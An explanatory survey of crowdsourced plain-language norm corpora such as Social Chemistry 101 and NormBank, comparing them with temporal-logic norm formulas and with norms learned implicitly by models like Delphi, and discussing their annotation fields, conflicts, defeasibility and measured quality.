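# Crowdsourced Plain-Language Norm Corpora: Between Formal Rules and Implicit Learning

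## What is a norm corpus, and what are the alternatives?

A norm corpus is a large collection of social or moral norms in ordinary language, usually with labels that record how people judge each one. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks over the internet, write most of the entries. AI researchers train models on these collections or give a model a written norm as input at run time (conditioning). The main corpora are Social Chemistry 101, with 292,000 short rules, and NormBank, with 155,000 norms that each apply to a particular situation.

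A norm corpus is a collection of norms written in plain language rather than formal logic, and it lies between two other ways of giving a machine norms. Engineers can write the norms in formal logic, so a program can test whether the machine obeyed them. Or they can rely on implicit learning, in which a model picks norms up from text, examples or feedback and the norms exist only in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis on norm-following agents, describes the trade-off. Logic-based methods are transparent, but they struggle in large and uncertain environments. Methods that learn from data or by trial and error handle such environments well but don't guarantee what the system has learned.

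### Doing, approving and punishing

*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) defines social norms as the informal, widely shared rules that govern behaviour in a group. Norms differ from laws in being informal. A town may have a noise ordinance with fixed hours and fines, but its residents will also have views about using kitchen appliances before dawn that aren't written into any law.

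What people do can differ from what they approve of, and Eriksson and colleagues asked about each separately. They surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 15 behaviours, such as singing, eating and cursing, in 10 situations, such as a library, a bus and a funeral. They had people rate how appropriate each behaviour was on one six-point scale and how common it was on another.

Common behavior and social norms can differ widely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which is a near-universal habit but not a social norm, because it does not depend on what people expect of each other. A norm can also exist where the behavior it calls for is rarely seen. During a famine, Ik hunters went out alone so that nobody could expect them to share their catch. An observer would have seen very little sharing, even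 though the norm of sharing explains why they hunted alone. People also misjudge each other. In one study, every landlord was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. On the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, which the entry sets out, people prefer to follow a norm provided that they expect others to follow it and to think it ought to be followed.

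A third matter is how people punish violations. *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life* (Molho, Tybur and colleagues, 2020) followed 257 people and analysed 1,507 responses to violations. People were more likely to confront an offender when they were the victim or had more power, and more likely to gossip when the violation was severe and they had less power. A neighbour who doesn't complain about a noisy kitchen may therefore still disapprove strongly. *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* reports that in countries where people rate ostracism and physical confrontation as less appropriate, they rate gossip as more appropriate.

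Norm corpora mostly record what people approve of. Psychologists often call patterns of approval "injunctive" norms and patterns of common behaviour "descriptive" norms. Corpus builders also call their entries "descriptive", but they mean that each entry records what some people approve of or expect and makes no claim about what is actually right.

### One norm in four forms

"It's rude to run the blender at 5am" is the stock example of the field. An engineer who wanted a household robot to obey it could write it in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events:

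G (fiveAM → ¬blenderOn)

The atomic propositions *fiveAM* and *blenderOn* are statements that are either true or false at a given moment. The sign ¬ means "not", the arrow means "if … then", and G means "at every time step from now on". The formula means that at every moment, if it is 5am, the blender is off.

That is one way to read the English. Perhaps the norm is really about sleep, in which case a better formula would be:

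G (neighbourAsleep → (¬blenderOn U ¬neighbourAsleep))

Here U means "until", so the formula requires that whenever the neighbour is asleep, the blender stays off until the neighbour is awake. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, give a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot a norm of the same form, that it should not talk to people while they are speaking. The two blender formulas give different results for a neighbour who works nights and sleeps at noon, and the English sentence can be read either way.

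Writing a rule as a formula gives it an exact meaning. A program can check which propositions were true at each step in a log of the robot's morning and determine whether the robot broke the rule. If *fiveAM* and *blenderOn* are both true at any step, the robot broke the first rule. This exactness can surprise the person who wrote the formula. In the standard definition, "until" also requires that the second condition eventually come true, so a robot that waits silently beside a neighbour who never wakes has violated the second formula.

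The formula omits the word "rude" and treats the norm as an obligation like any other, although rudeness is milder than that. Kasenberg and Scheutz recover some of the difference with numerical weights, which someone has to choose. They assign 1 to keeping the rooms clean, 5 to not talking over people, 200 to avoiding damage to the robot and 40,000 to not letting humans come to harm. When the robot cannot obey every norm, it suspends some, with a penalty that grows with their weight.

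The larger problem is the vocabulary. Logic can only combine propositions from a fixed list that someone has already written, which is the rule's formal vocabulary. At each moment, a labelling function takes the state of the world, perhaps a camera image, and returns the set of propositions that are true. A clock can supply *fiveAM* and a power sensor can supply *blenderOn*, but *neighbourAsleep* is much harder, and no sensor detects rudeness. As *Do It for HER* (2026) notes, engineers have to implement this function separately, and most work treats it as a black box. Even *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) opens with a definition in which the set of propositions is finite and the labelling function is perfect. In *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) call it unrealistic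 to assume that the function is known in advance. They trained an agent to learn it from images and occasional rewards, and the agent did about as well as one that had the true function. This is real progress on labelling, but the agent still had no way to add propositions to the list, which in their grid-world example had five entries: *pickaxe*, *apple*, *door*, *egg* and *lava*.

The second form of the blender norm is an English sentence. It comes from *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020), which calls such a sentence a rule-of-thumb, or RoT, and defines it as a cultural norm "structured as the judgment of an action". Here the judgment is "it's rude" and the action is running the blender at 5am. A crowdworker with no training in logic can write an RoT about anything, because nobody has to draw up a list of propositions first. The sentence keeps the judgment and hints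 at the reason, so any reader can guess that the problem is noise and extend the rule to a coffee grinder.

But it is unclear whether the sentence covers 5:40, or a farmhouse a mile from the nearest neighbour. RoTs also conflict with one another, and nothing in the text determines which takes priority. For the situation "punching a friend who stole from me", Forbes and colleagues list four: it is unacceptable to injure a person, people should not steal, it is bad to betray a friend, and it is OK to want revenge. A program that has only these four sentences cannot weigh them against one another, as a reader easily can.

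A third form keeps ordinary words and puts the circumstances into separate fields. Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) built *NormBank* this way. In its style, the blender norm would look roughly like this:

- Setting: home
- Behaviour: run the blender
- Constraints: time of day is "5am" AND PERSON's role is "upstairs neighbour"
- Label: unexpected

Each constraint is one condition on the situation, so a reader can change one and see whether the label should change too. If the behaviour moves to a café and the person is a cook on the early shift, "unexpected" becomes "expected". But someone has to think of the conditions that matter. The labels also mix whether people approve of a behaviour with how common it is. In NormBank, "unexpected" covers both behaviour that people forbid or stigmatise and behaviour that is merely very improbable.

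In the fourth form, a model learns norms from examples instead of storing them as written rules. After seeing enough sentences about noise, neighbours and early mornings, it tends to answer "it's rude" when someone describes the blender. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* describes the best-known case, Delphi, which Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments. Most of these came from Social Chemistry 101, and the full collection is called the Commonsense Norm Bank (a different resource from NormBank). Delphi calls killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong, although no engineer wrote a rule about bears. Such a model handles new cases easily, but nobody can open it and find the sentence responsible for an answer, even though its training data consisted of readable judgments.

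Unease about learning norms implicitly predates chatbots. *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2017) reports criticism of systems that infer a hidden reward from a person's behaviour, because the result may be hard to explain, especially for ethical behaviour. It proposes inferring temporal-logic formulas from the behaviour instead, which makes the norm readable but again restricts it to a fixed vocabulary.

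### Norms with exceptions

A norm is defeasible if it holds by default but gives way to further facts. For example, running a blender at 5am is normally rude, but not if everyone in the building is already up to share a taxi to the airport. The norm still stands, but it doesn't apply that morning.

Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Thinking Like a Skeptic*, give an example of the same pattern outside ethics. We infer that X flies because X is a bird, then withdraw the inference when we learn that X is a penguin. Such reasoning is non-monotonic, meaning that new information can remove a conclusion. In classical logic, whatever follows from a set of premises still follows after we add another premise, so the travellers' smoothie violates the formula G (fiveAM → ¬blenderOn) no matter what else is true.

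Logicians have known this for a long time and have built systems for it since around 1980. In such a system, an engineer can write that the blender must stay off at 5am unless everyone is awake. But the list of exceptions has no natural end. A fire alarm may have already woken the street, the flat may be soundproof, or the neighbours may be away. AI researchers met an early version of this difficulty, called the qualification problem, when they tried to list every condition that an ordinary action needs to succeed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, John McCarthy proposed that a reasoner should assume the situation is as free of oddities as its knowledge allows. This assumption makes reasoning possible, but it doesn't specify which oddities would matter to the neighbours.

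A norm written in English can leave its exceptions unstated. "It's rude to run the blender at 5am" works like "birds fly", which *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) classes as a generic, a generalisation that tolerates exceptions. People still accept that birds fly even though penguins don't. Whether a model that reads the blender sentence also infers the right exceptions is an empirical question.

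### Inspectability and brittleness

People who praise written rules for being open to inspection may mean any of four properties, and a system can have one without the others.

- Read: a person can look at the rule and understand what it asks for.
- Trace: a person can start from a decision, such as the robot's refusal to make a smoothie, and find the rule that produced it.
- Edit: a person can change "5am" to "7am" and the robot will then stay quiet at 6:30, with no side effects elsewhere.
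- Check: a person or a program can determine whether what the robot did complied with the rule.

The temporal-logic formula is very easy to check once its labelling function works, but hard to read for anyone who has not studied logic. Anybody can read the RoT, but two careful people could look at the same log and disagree about whether a blender at 5:40 broke it. Editing a rule and tracing decisions to it both depend on the system around it. If a model receives the sentence as input but acts mostly on habits from its training, the sentence is still legible but has little effect on the decision. A person could change "5am" to "7am" without changing what the model does. A norm that exists only in weights cannot be read directly, although anyone can still put questions to the model and judge its answers.

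Jiang and colleagues call the old rule-based AI "astonishingly brittle" when it meets the variety of the real world, a phrase that covers failures with three different causes. The first is missing vocabulary. If the list of propositions has *blenderOn* but no entry for a leaf blower, a robot can run a leaf blower at 5am and comply with every formula it has. The second is a missing exception, as with the travellers. Every relevant object is on the list, but the rule still gives the wrong answer because its writer did not foresee the case. The third is sensitivity to wording. "Running the blender at 5am" and "making a smoothie before dawn" may describe the same event, and a system that classifies the first as wrong and the second as acceptable has failed even though its rule was fine.

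Once the labelling function has mapped a situation to symbols, formulas are immune to the wording problem, because *blenderOn* is the same symbol however anyone describes the kitchen. Plain sentences largely avoid the vocabulary problem but are fully exposed to the wording problem. Switching from logic to English could therefore replace one kind of brittleness with another. To detect this, an experiment would need to both add new objects and rephrase old situations.

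### The hope and two doubts

Ziems and colleagues argue for norm corpora because natural language is flexible and highly expressive, which makes it a promising medium for knowledge of social norms. The hope is that a sentence can be as readable as a handbook rule while the model using it supplies the common sense that a formula lacks. This approach fits what Kasenberg and Scheutz, who work in logic, want from any representation of norms. They want it to depend on context, and they want an agent to be able to cite it when blamed for its behaviour and to learn it from natural-language instructions, ideally in one go.

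Proponents of formal logic doubt that compliance with a plain sentence can be checked, because the sentence has no exact meaning. Someone has to decide whether a borderline case complies. People make these decisions slowly and will disagree, while a model would rely on the norms in its own weights, which the written rule was supposed to make visible. Some researchers respond with hybrid systems that translate sentences into logical formulas or put a logic-based supervisor over a learning agent.

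The opposite doubt is that capable models have already learned everyday norms from ordinary text and no longer need crowdworkers to write them down. Jiang and colleagues argued against this when they built Delphi. On held-out examples from the Commonsense Norm Bank, Delphi matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8% of the time, while GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, matched them 79.5% of the time without being shown any examples. The comparison favours Delphi, which had trained on judgments from the same collection and in the same format, and far stronger models have since replaced GPT-4. But the doubt is mainly about brittleness, and even a model that predicted human judgments perfectly would give its owner no written norm to read before the model acts or to edit when it acts badly.

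## How was Social Chemistry 101 built, and what does one of its rules contain?

Around 2020, language models could write fluent English but could not reliably describe how people would react to everyday events. In a talk on the corpus, Forbes and colleagues gave the example of two models continuing the line "Today my roommate used the blender at 5am! I was…". GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, produced a narrator in disbelief who found it "so amazing". GPT-3, its much larger successor, produced an angry narrator who banged on the door in one attempt, and a narrator who went for a run and wept tears of joy in another. Forbes and colleagues built Social Chemistry 101 so that models could learn the expected reaction from rules written by people.

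### From a headline to a rule

Social Chemistry 101 began with 104,000 one-sentence situations from four sources. Two are the Reddit forums r/confessions and r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe something they did and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. The other two are ROCStories, a collection of very short everyday stories, and the archive of the newspaper advice column Dear Abby. The situations include "Asking my boyfriend to stop being friends with his ex" from Reddit, "Pushy party guests make themselves too much at home" from Dear Abby, and "After I cleaned everything, I made dinner and another mess" from ROCStories.

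Three of these sources over-represent situations in which something has gone wrong. People write to an advice column, for example, when they have a problem, so the corpus contains many quarrels between partners, relatives and roommates. It is less likely to include norms that everybody follows without thinking, although uneventful sentences like the one about dinner partly make up for this.

One sentence also gives workers very little to judge by. On r/AmITheAsshole, the person asking normally gives a full account below the headline, and readers reply with fixed codes. *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (Lee and Goldwasser, 2022) lists these codes, which include INFO, for "not enough info". The corpus keeps the headline and drops the account, and an RoT has no field where a worker could note what else they would want to know.

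For each situation, a crowdworker wrote between one and five RoTs. Each had to be a sentence that made sense on its own, joined a judgment to an action, and was neither vague nor too specific. "She shouldn't have done that" would fail because readers would need the situation to understand it. "It's bad to be inconsiderate" would be too vague to guide anyone, and "It's rude to run a blender at 5am when your roommate has an exam and the kitchen door is broken" would be too specific to reuse.

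The requirement that rules be moderately general makes them reusable, but it also discourages workers from writing down the circumstances behind their judgments. For the situation "my roommate ran the blender at 5am", Forbes and colleagues give the RoT "it's rude to make loud noises while others are sleeping". This is a better rule than the stock sentence about blenders. It also covers coffee grinders, and it doesn't condemn travellers who are all awake at 5am to catch a flight, because the worker named the reason (people are asleep) instead of a sign of it (the early hour), though the format didn't require this.

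The workers produced 292,000 RoTs, nearly three per situation. About 260,000 are unique, so roughly one in nine is a duplicate.

### One rule, field by field

Workers then broke each RoT down into 12 attributes, some in free text and most chosen from a fixed list. Forbes and colleagues show the result for an RoT from the boyfriend example, which tells people not to let their SO (significant other) feel less important than a former partner. Its main fields look like this:

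| Field | Possible values | This RoT |
|---|---|---|
| Target | any character in the situation, or nobody listed | the boyfriend |
| Judgment | free text | "you should" |
| Action | free text | making sure your SO doesn't feel like a lower priority |
| Social judgment | five steps from very bad to very good | good |
| Anticipated agreement | five bands from under 1% to over 99% | common |
| Cultural pressure | five steps from strong pressure against to strong pressure for | strong |
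| Legality | legal, tolerated or illegal | legal |
| Moral foundations | any of five | care/harm, loyalty/betrayal |
| Taking action | five steps from explicitly not to explicit | hypothetical |

The target matters because a situation usually involves more than one person. The narrator is asking whether she did wrong, but this rule is advice for her boyfriend. "Taking action" records whether the character does what the rule describes. The headline doesn't show how the boyfriend treats her, so the value is "hypothetical".

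Social judgment rates how good or bad an action is, while cultural pressure rates how much other people push for or against it, and the two can differ. Forbes and colleagues illustrate the scales with the situation "wanting to call the cops on my neighbors". On the scale of cultural pressure, not being friends with your neighbours is discretionary, while people feel pressure against calling the police on them. On the scale of social judgment, calling the authorities over a rude neighbour is bad, and calling them when you see a crime is merely expected.

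Anticipated agreement is a worker's guess at what share of people would agree, and "common" means about 75% to 90%. The figure doesn't come from a poll, and the corpus doesn't define which public workers should have in mind. Workers made one guess for the RoT as a whole and another for the social judgment of the action.

The moral foundations come from a psychological theory that traces moral intuitions to a few basic concerns. The remaining three are fairness/cheating, authority/subversion and sanctity/degradation. These labels give a rough idea of the reason behind a rule, which is useful to a reader who wants to extend it, but "care/harm" is much less specific than "because people are asleep".

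Workers also sorted each RoT into one or more of four categories: morality or ethics, social norms, advice, and "it is what it is", for plain descriptions. Many entries are not norms. One RoT, written for the sentence about the messy kitchen, is "Making dinner is economical as opposed to eating out." This is probably true, but eating out doesn't break a rule.

That RoT is among the few that 50 workers broke down independently, and their answers show how much the labels can depend on the worker. Different workers categorized it as advice, description, a social norm and a matter of morality. Most saw no moral foundation in it, but one chose fairness and another chose both care and sanctity. Some rated making dinner as good and others as neutral. One rated it as bad after splitting the sentence in the wrong place and marking "as opposed to eating out" as the judgment. Another decided that the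 sentence described an experience rather than something a person chooses to do, which left the remaining action fields blank.

Most RoTs have no such check, because a single worker filled in the fields. In *Annotation Imputation to Individualize Predictions*, Lowmanstone, Wan and colleagues (2023) count 400 RoTs with 50 labels each and 8,007 with five. For the rest, a reader sees one person's estimate of what most people think and can't tell whether it was careful. Software can't easily fill the gap by predicting what other workers would have answered. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 collections of ratings, including both of these subsets, and found larger errors for people who tend to disagree with everyone else, whose answers would be the most informative about a disputed norm.

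The free-text judgment is the most expressive field and the hardest to compute with. Workers wrote phrases such as "it's rude", "it's understandable" and "it's kind". Later users have often reduced these to a few categories. *TrustGPT* (2023), a benchmark for language models, maps the judgments onto good, bad and okay. "Expected" becomes "good", while "it's rude" and "it's wrong" both become "bad", so anyone who wants to tell rudeness from wrongdoing has to go back to the original sentence.

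### Rules that pull in different directions

Other workers read the headline about the boyfriend differently. Two of their RoTs support him: nobody should dictate whose company someone else keeps, and there is nothing wrong with remaining on good terms with a former partner. Two others support the narrator, since people may ask a partner to give up something that bothers them, and disliking a partner's friendship with an ex is understandable.

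All of these are reasonable, and Forbes and colleagues present the variety as a strength, since a corpus with one verdict per situation would hide real disagreement. But, as with the four rules about punching a thieving friend, the corpus doesn't rank them. Its labels for anticipated agreement and cultural pressure describe how people regard each RoT on its own, so a program couldn't use them to decide which RoT should take priority. Nearly everybody may agree both that you shouldn't choose your partner's friends and that you can voice discomfort, but that doesn't determine which matters more when the friend is an ex. Kasenberg and Scheutz's vacuum-cleaning robot did have numerical weights for this purpose.

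The showcase example also makes opposing RoTs seem more common in the corpus than they are. Lee and Goldwasser give another balanced case, about asking someone at the gym to stop talking. Under one RoT, people are allowed not to want new friends, and under the other, they are expected to be kind to extroverts who start a conversation. But Lee and Goldwasser found that many of the Reddit situations had only a few RoTs, most of which supported a single side. They added opposing RoTs by swapping the judgment words, changing "it is okay" to "it is not okay", until every situation had five. This gave their model opposing rules to choose from, but a rule made this way is not evidence that anybody holds it. The lack of an opposing RoT in the original corpus doesn't show that nobody would object either, because one worker may simply have written two sentences and stopped.

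In their experiment, they tried to learn the ranking from another source, 30 very active Reddit commenters. They represented each commenter by past comments and trained a model to predict whether that person would call a new situation acceptable. The model learned which of the five RoTs to weigh most heavily for each commenter. It scored 61.05 out of 100 on the F1 measure of accuracy, against 48.77 for random guessing. A version that used only the comments scored 60.83, a difference well within the variation between runs. The written rules therefore did almost nothing to improve the predictions here, though they did give readers a sentence to look at beside each prediction.

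### The Neural Norm Transformer

Forbes and colleagues wanted models to produce rules for situations that no worker had seen. They trained several existing language models on the corpus and called the resulting system the Neural Norm Transformer. Write *s* for a situation, *r* for an RoT and *b* for its attributes. The full task is to estimate p(r, b | s), the probability of a particular rule with particular attributes, given the situation. By the ordinary rules of probability, this splits into two factors:

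p(r, b | s) = p(b | s) × p(r | s, b)

The first factor covers the choice of attributes, for instance that the rule will condemn something, with strong cultural pressure behind it. The second covers the wording of a rule that fits both the situation and those attributes. A language model handles each factor one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the second expands into a product over the tokens of the rule:

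p(r | s, b) = p(r₁ | s, b) × p(r₂ | s, b, r₁) × p(r₃ | s, b, r₁, r₂) × …

The model receives the situation, the attributes and the RoT as one sequence, in that order, with separators between them. Forbes and colleagues also trained it on rearranged and shortened sequences. In some, the attributes come last, so the model learns to label a given rule, p(b | s, r). In others, it produces only the rule or only the attributes.

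The two ways of generating a rule use different parts of the equation. In free generation, the model receives only the situation and generates the attributes, then a rule to match. In controlled generation, a person chooses the attributes and the model writes a rule to fit them, which uses p(r | s, b) alone. For example, someone could request a rule about the police and the neighbours expressing approval of an action that almost everyone would accept, then a controversial one. Forbes and colleagues rate free generation as moderately hard and controlled generation as difficult.

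The human evaluation from 2020 is now mainly of historical interest because its models were tiny by current standards. People rated how relevant each rule was to its situation on a scale from 1 to 3. Rules written by T5, a Google model of the period, averaged 2.78, compared with 2.00 for existing rules chosen by a retrieval system and 1.25 for rules drawn at random. Retrieval did noticeably worse than T5 even with 292,000 rules to choose from, so the model had learned something more general than a list of rules.

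Control over the attributes was much weaker. Micro-F1 scores for individual attributes ranged from 0.28 to 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match. For a question with one right answer, micro-F1 is the share answered correctly. Average adherence was 0.67 in free generation and 0.63 in controlled generation. Some of the higher scores may overstate the model's control, because if nearly every action in a test is legal, a model that ignores the legality field will still match it nearly every time.

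A rule can be relevant without having the right content. For "Paying off my husband's loans without asking", a worker wrote that you should help out your partner financially. The model wrote that partners should agree on how to handle the family finances. Both rules are on topic, and the presenter gave the model's version an A in his talk. But the worker's rule supports paying the loans, and the model's rule counts against doing so without asking. Judging rules by relevance also favours safe generalities. For a narrator who tattooed her sleeping boyfriend, the worker objected to marking someone permanently without consent, while the model objected to hurting your significant other. The presenter called the model's rule "too generic" and gave it a C+.

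The gap between relevance and control affects whether people can steer such a system by editing its inputs. Changing an attribute from "good" to "bad" should change the rule accordingly, but in 2020 the generated rules followed their attributes only loosely. They followed them almost as loosely when the model had chosen the attributes itself, so awkward requests can't be the main explanation. The labels are probably part of the problem. Where workers disagree about whether a sentence is advice or morality, a model trained on their answers has no consistent distinction to learn, and no model could score a perfect 1.

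### What the format shows and what it leaves out

Anyone can read the corpus without training. Forbes and colleagues demonstrate this by searching it for "smok", which returns rules against smoking indoors and exposing others to second-hand smoke, and one that permits asking people not to smoke in your car. A critic can point to the exact sentence they disagree with. The released data also link every RoT to its situation and to anonymous numbers for the worker who wrote it and the worker who labelled it, so a suspicious pattern can be traced to one person's entries. Delphi's weights, which derive largely from this corpus, can't be read or traced in this way.

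The same search returns "Depending on where you live, there's nothing wrong with a little recreational smoke." Its author put the condition in the sentence because none of the 12 attributes records when a rule applies. The legality field takes the value "legal" or "illegal" without naming a country, and the target field identifies a character in the headline but not the role or age that might make the rule fit. A program would have to interpret the English to determine whether the smoking rule holds in Singapore.

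Rudinger and colleagues later used RoTs, which state a default without the facts that would cancel it, as part of the raw material for their test of defeasible reasoning. *NLI under the Microscope* (2025) describes how crowdworkers received an RoT with no situation attached and wrote a further fact that strengthened or weakened it.

In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) roughly measure how often a rule's verdict holds for the case it came from. They selected 450 situations in which an RoT condemned something and applied to the person doing it, removed hypothetical and underspecified cases, and had 871 new people judge the situations. The raters found 78% of them socially inappropriate and 73% morally wrong, so about a quarter of the acts that had attracted a negative rule did not seem wrong to them. The new raters may have had different values from the original workers,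 or some of the rules may be sound in general but wrong for the particular case. An RoT doesn't contain enough information to tell which explanation is right.

Social Chemistry 101 also omits who enforces a norm, which was the main interest of Rai and colleagues. Their participants expected close friends and family to do nothing about a violation 22% of the time, and strangers to do nothing 60% of the time. Social Chemistry 101 has one value for cultural pressure per action, whoever is watching. A robot using it to decide whether to speak up about bad manners would have the same value for its owner's sister and for a stranger on the bus.

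The situations give as little detail as the rules, and small additions can change how the behaviour is judged. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) added emotions to situations from the corpus. Most of the models it tested rated the behaviour as more acceptable when the emotion was positive and less acceptable when it was negative. Whether feelings should matter that much is debatable, but the original headline usually doesn't state them.

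A worker could have written every relevant condition into the sentence, as the worker who wrote the smoking rule did. This was unlikely, because workers were given one situation and asked for a general rule, so they rarely had to imagine the same behaviour somewhere else. Ziems and colleagues call their method for NormBank essentially the reverse. They started from a behaviour and asked workers for the different circumstances in which people would expect it, allow it or object to it.

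## How does NormBank attach conditions to a norm?

Delphi, the model trained mostly on Social Chemistry 101, rates heavy breathing and asking someone about their sex life as inappropriate. Ziems and colleagues point out that athletes breathe heavily on a running track and that doctors ask about sex in routine check-ups. Delphi's answers are understandable, because someone who hears "breathing heavily" with no context will probably picture it on a crowded bus, where it would be unpleasant. But the answers leave out the assumed situation, so nobody can see or correct it.

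NormBank records the situation as part of each norm. Each worker received a behaviour and a setting, such as spitting at a dentist's office, and described when the behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected there. The same behaviour can therefore appear under several labels, each with the conditions under which it applies.

Ziems and colleagues took this idea partly from contrast sets, which are groups of test examples that differ slightly but have different right answers. A model can't do well on such a group by learning only that spitting is rude. Dancing, for instance, is okay in most casual places, and people expect it from a professional dancer. It is okay for a young child to dance in a hospital waiting room, but not for an adult visiting a dying relative.

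### The five parts of a scene

Nobody can list every circumstance that might matter, so Ziems and colleagues gave workers a structured menu of conditions called SCENE, for Situational Constraints for social Expectations, Norms, and Etiquette (an unrelated 2026 benchmark has the same name). Its structure comes from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared social life to theatre in *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life*. In his account, people play roles on a set in front of an audience that has a sense of what is in character. A waiter may be charming at the table and mock the customers in the kitchen, because the audience there is different.

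SCENE divides a situation into five parts:

| Part | Examples | Where the list came from | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | bus, elevator, restaurant | a database of common words and a collection of film scenes | 129 |
| Environment | time of day, noise, weather, country | research on how norms form, plus workers' suggestions | 404 |
| Roles | waiter, customer | GPT-3 | 928 |
| Attributes | age bracket, religion, diet, "dizzy" | research on social norms, plus general adjectives | 578 |
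| Behaviours | drink coffee, spit | GPT-3 | about 113 per setting |

Workers can also place conditions on a second person, labeled OTHER, who represents Goffman's audience. In one entry, smoking a cigar in a limousine is okay if the smoker is an adult, the other person is neither a young child nor bothered by smoke, and the limousine has no rule against it. Social Chemistry 101 has no fields for conditions like these.

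GPT-3 generated the lists of roles and behaviours. For roles, Ziems and colleagues gave it an opening such as "Some roles at a casino:" and collected what it added. For behaviours, they prompted it for things you would do in a setting and things you would never do there, sometimes with an attribute attached ("if you were…"). The "never" prompts and the attributes were meant to steer the model away from obvious answers. A language model prompted only for what people do in a café will probably list ordering coffee and chatting with friends.

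GPT-3 produced an average of 776.5 behaviours per setting, of which 112.6 remained after automatic filters and manual checking. One filter deleted negating phrases such as "forget to" and "refuse to", so "refuse to tip" would become "tip". A norm against not tipping therefore has to appear as an entry in which tipping is expected.

So the norms' topics came mostly from a language model, while people chose the conditions. If GPT-3 never generated a behaviour for a setting, workers had no reason to write norms about it there.

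### How conditions combine

Ziems and colleagues introduce the format with the example of drinking hot coffee. People encourage a customer to drink it in a café, but a barista who drinks it while working there goes against the norm, and so does a child who drinks it in a classroom. The customer and the barista have the same coffee in the same café, which shows that the norm depends on the person's role.

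Each constraint has four components: a category, a name, a relation and a value. In "the temperature is freezing", the category is environment, the name is temperature, the relation is "is" and the value is "freezing". The relation can also be "is not". Workers join constraints with AND to describe one set of circumstances, and join several sets with OR. Logicians call this arrangement disjunctive normal form, or an OR of ANDs. Spitting at a dentist's office, for example, is unexpected when:

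(PERSON's role is "dentist") OR (PERSON's role is "patient" AND PERSON's behaviour is "checking in")

The first bracket covers a dentist who spits in any situation, and the second covers a patient who spits while checking in. This rule therefore doesn't prohibit a patient from rinsing and spitting in the dentist's chair. In the released data, each bracket is a separate entry with the same label.

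Ziems and colleagues give a more elaborate example from the workers' screen. Asking for a toothbrush at the dentist's is expected if the person asking is a child who is about to leave and the other person is a dental hygienist. It is also expected if the person asking is brushing someone's teeth and the other person is a dental assistant.

People easily confuse AND with OR, so workers had to answer at least five of six test questions correctly to continue. In one question, a worker wants to record when eating shrimp in a restaurant is unexpected. The worker knows that Judaism, Hinduism, and vegan and vegetarian diets rule out shellfish, and joins all four conditions with AND. The conditions need OR, because AND describes one person who is Jewish, Hindu, vegan and vegetarian at once. To record when eating shrimp is okay, however, the worker should write that the person is *not* Jewish AND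 *not* Hindu AND *not* vegan AND *not* vegetarian.

Even a worker who handles AND and OR perfectly can't work out a label by adding up the conditions. In a footnote, Ziems and colleagues give the example of a waiter and a soda. Most people may have a soda on the job, and a waiter may have a soda. But a waiter on the job may not. Written as ordinary logical rules, these would be:

- working → okay
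- waiter → okay
- working AND waiter → not okay

In classical logic, these rules contradict each other for any waiter on shift, because the first makes the soda okay and the third makes it not okay. They are consistent only if the first two are defeasible, as NormBank's norms are.

The corpus is much harder to complete because the labels for separate conditions don't add up. If they did, a few thousand well-chosen conditions would cover a huge number of situations. Instead, each combination may need its own judgment. NormBank's 63,000 unique constraints can form almost two billion pairs, and each pair could have a different effect on each behaviour. Most of these pairs are irrelevant or absurd, but 155,000 norms are still only a small sample, so a person or a model has to fill in the rest.

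The format also leaves some conflicts unresolved. In one entry, making small talk on a campus is okay for someone attending a discussion group. In another, it is expected of a talkative person when the other person is willing to talk. A talkative student in a discussion group can meet both sets of conditions. Logicians often settle such conflicts by applying the more specific rule, so "penguins don't fly" overrides "birds fly". This works for the waiter, but neither small-talk entry is more specific than the other.

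### Are the entries correct?

Workers attached 408,000 constraints to the 155,000 norms, an average of 2.63 per norm. If workers covered all of the roughly 14,500 pairs of setting and behaviour, each pair has about eleven norms on average.

Ziems and colleagues took more care over quality than builders of crowdsourced corpora often do. They recruited workers who lived in the United States and had strong records on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Workers who passed a test then did a trial version of the job, where they received 75 to 200 words of personal feedback on each submission and needed three good submissions to move on. Median pay was $30 an hour. The researchers later audited three random samples of 250 annotations.

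Part of that pay was a bonus of 18 cents for each additional constraint. Ziems and colleagues meant it to encourage creativity, but it may also have encouraged padding. Under one entry, going for a walk on a country road is okay for someone who isn't naked and doesn't have Alzheimer's disease, appendicitis, blood poisoning, a broken leg, diarrhoea, Ebola, heart failure, malaria or pneumonia. These conditions are all sensible, but a worker could keep adding others, such as plague or a sprained ankle, which is the qualification problem again.

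Outside evaluators then judged a sample of the finished entries. They found 82.5% of situations sensible, meaning all the conditions could be true at once. They rated about 82% of constraints as relevant and 72.9% as helping to describe a human rule or expectation. But they found only 55% of situations correct, meaning a majority agreed that the conditions led to the label.

Ziems and colleagues attribute the disagreements between workers to differences in perspective, which probably stem from age, profession and worldview. They give the example of honouring your ancestors on Cambodian New Year. One worker, who probably knew the tradition, marked this as normal, and another, who didn't, marked it as unexpected.

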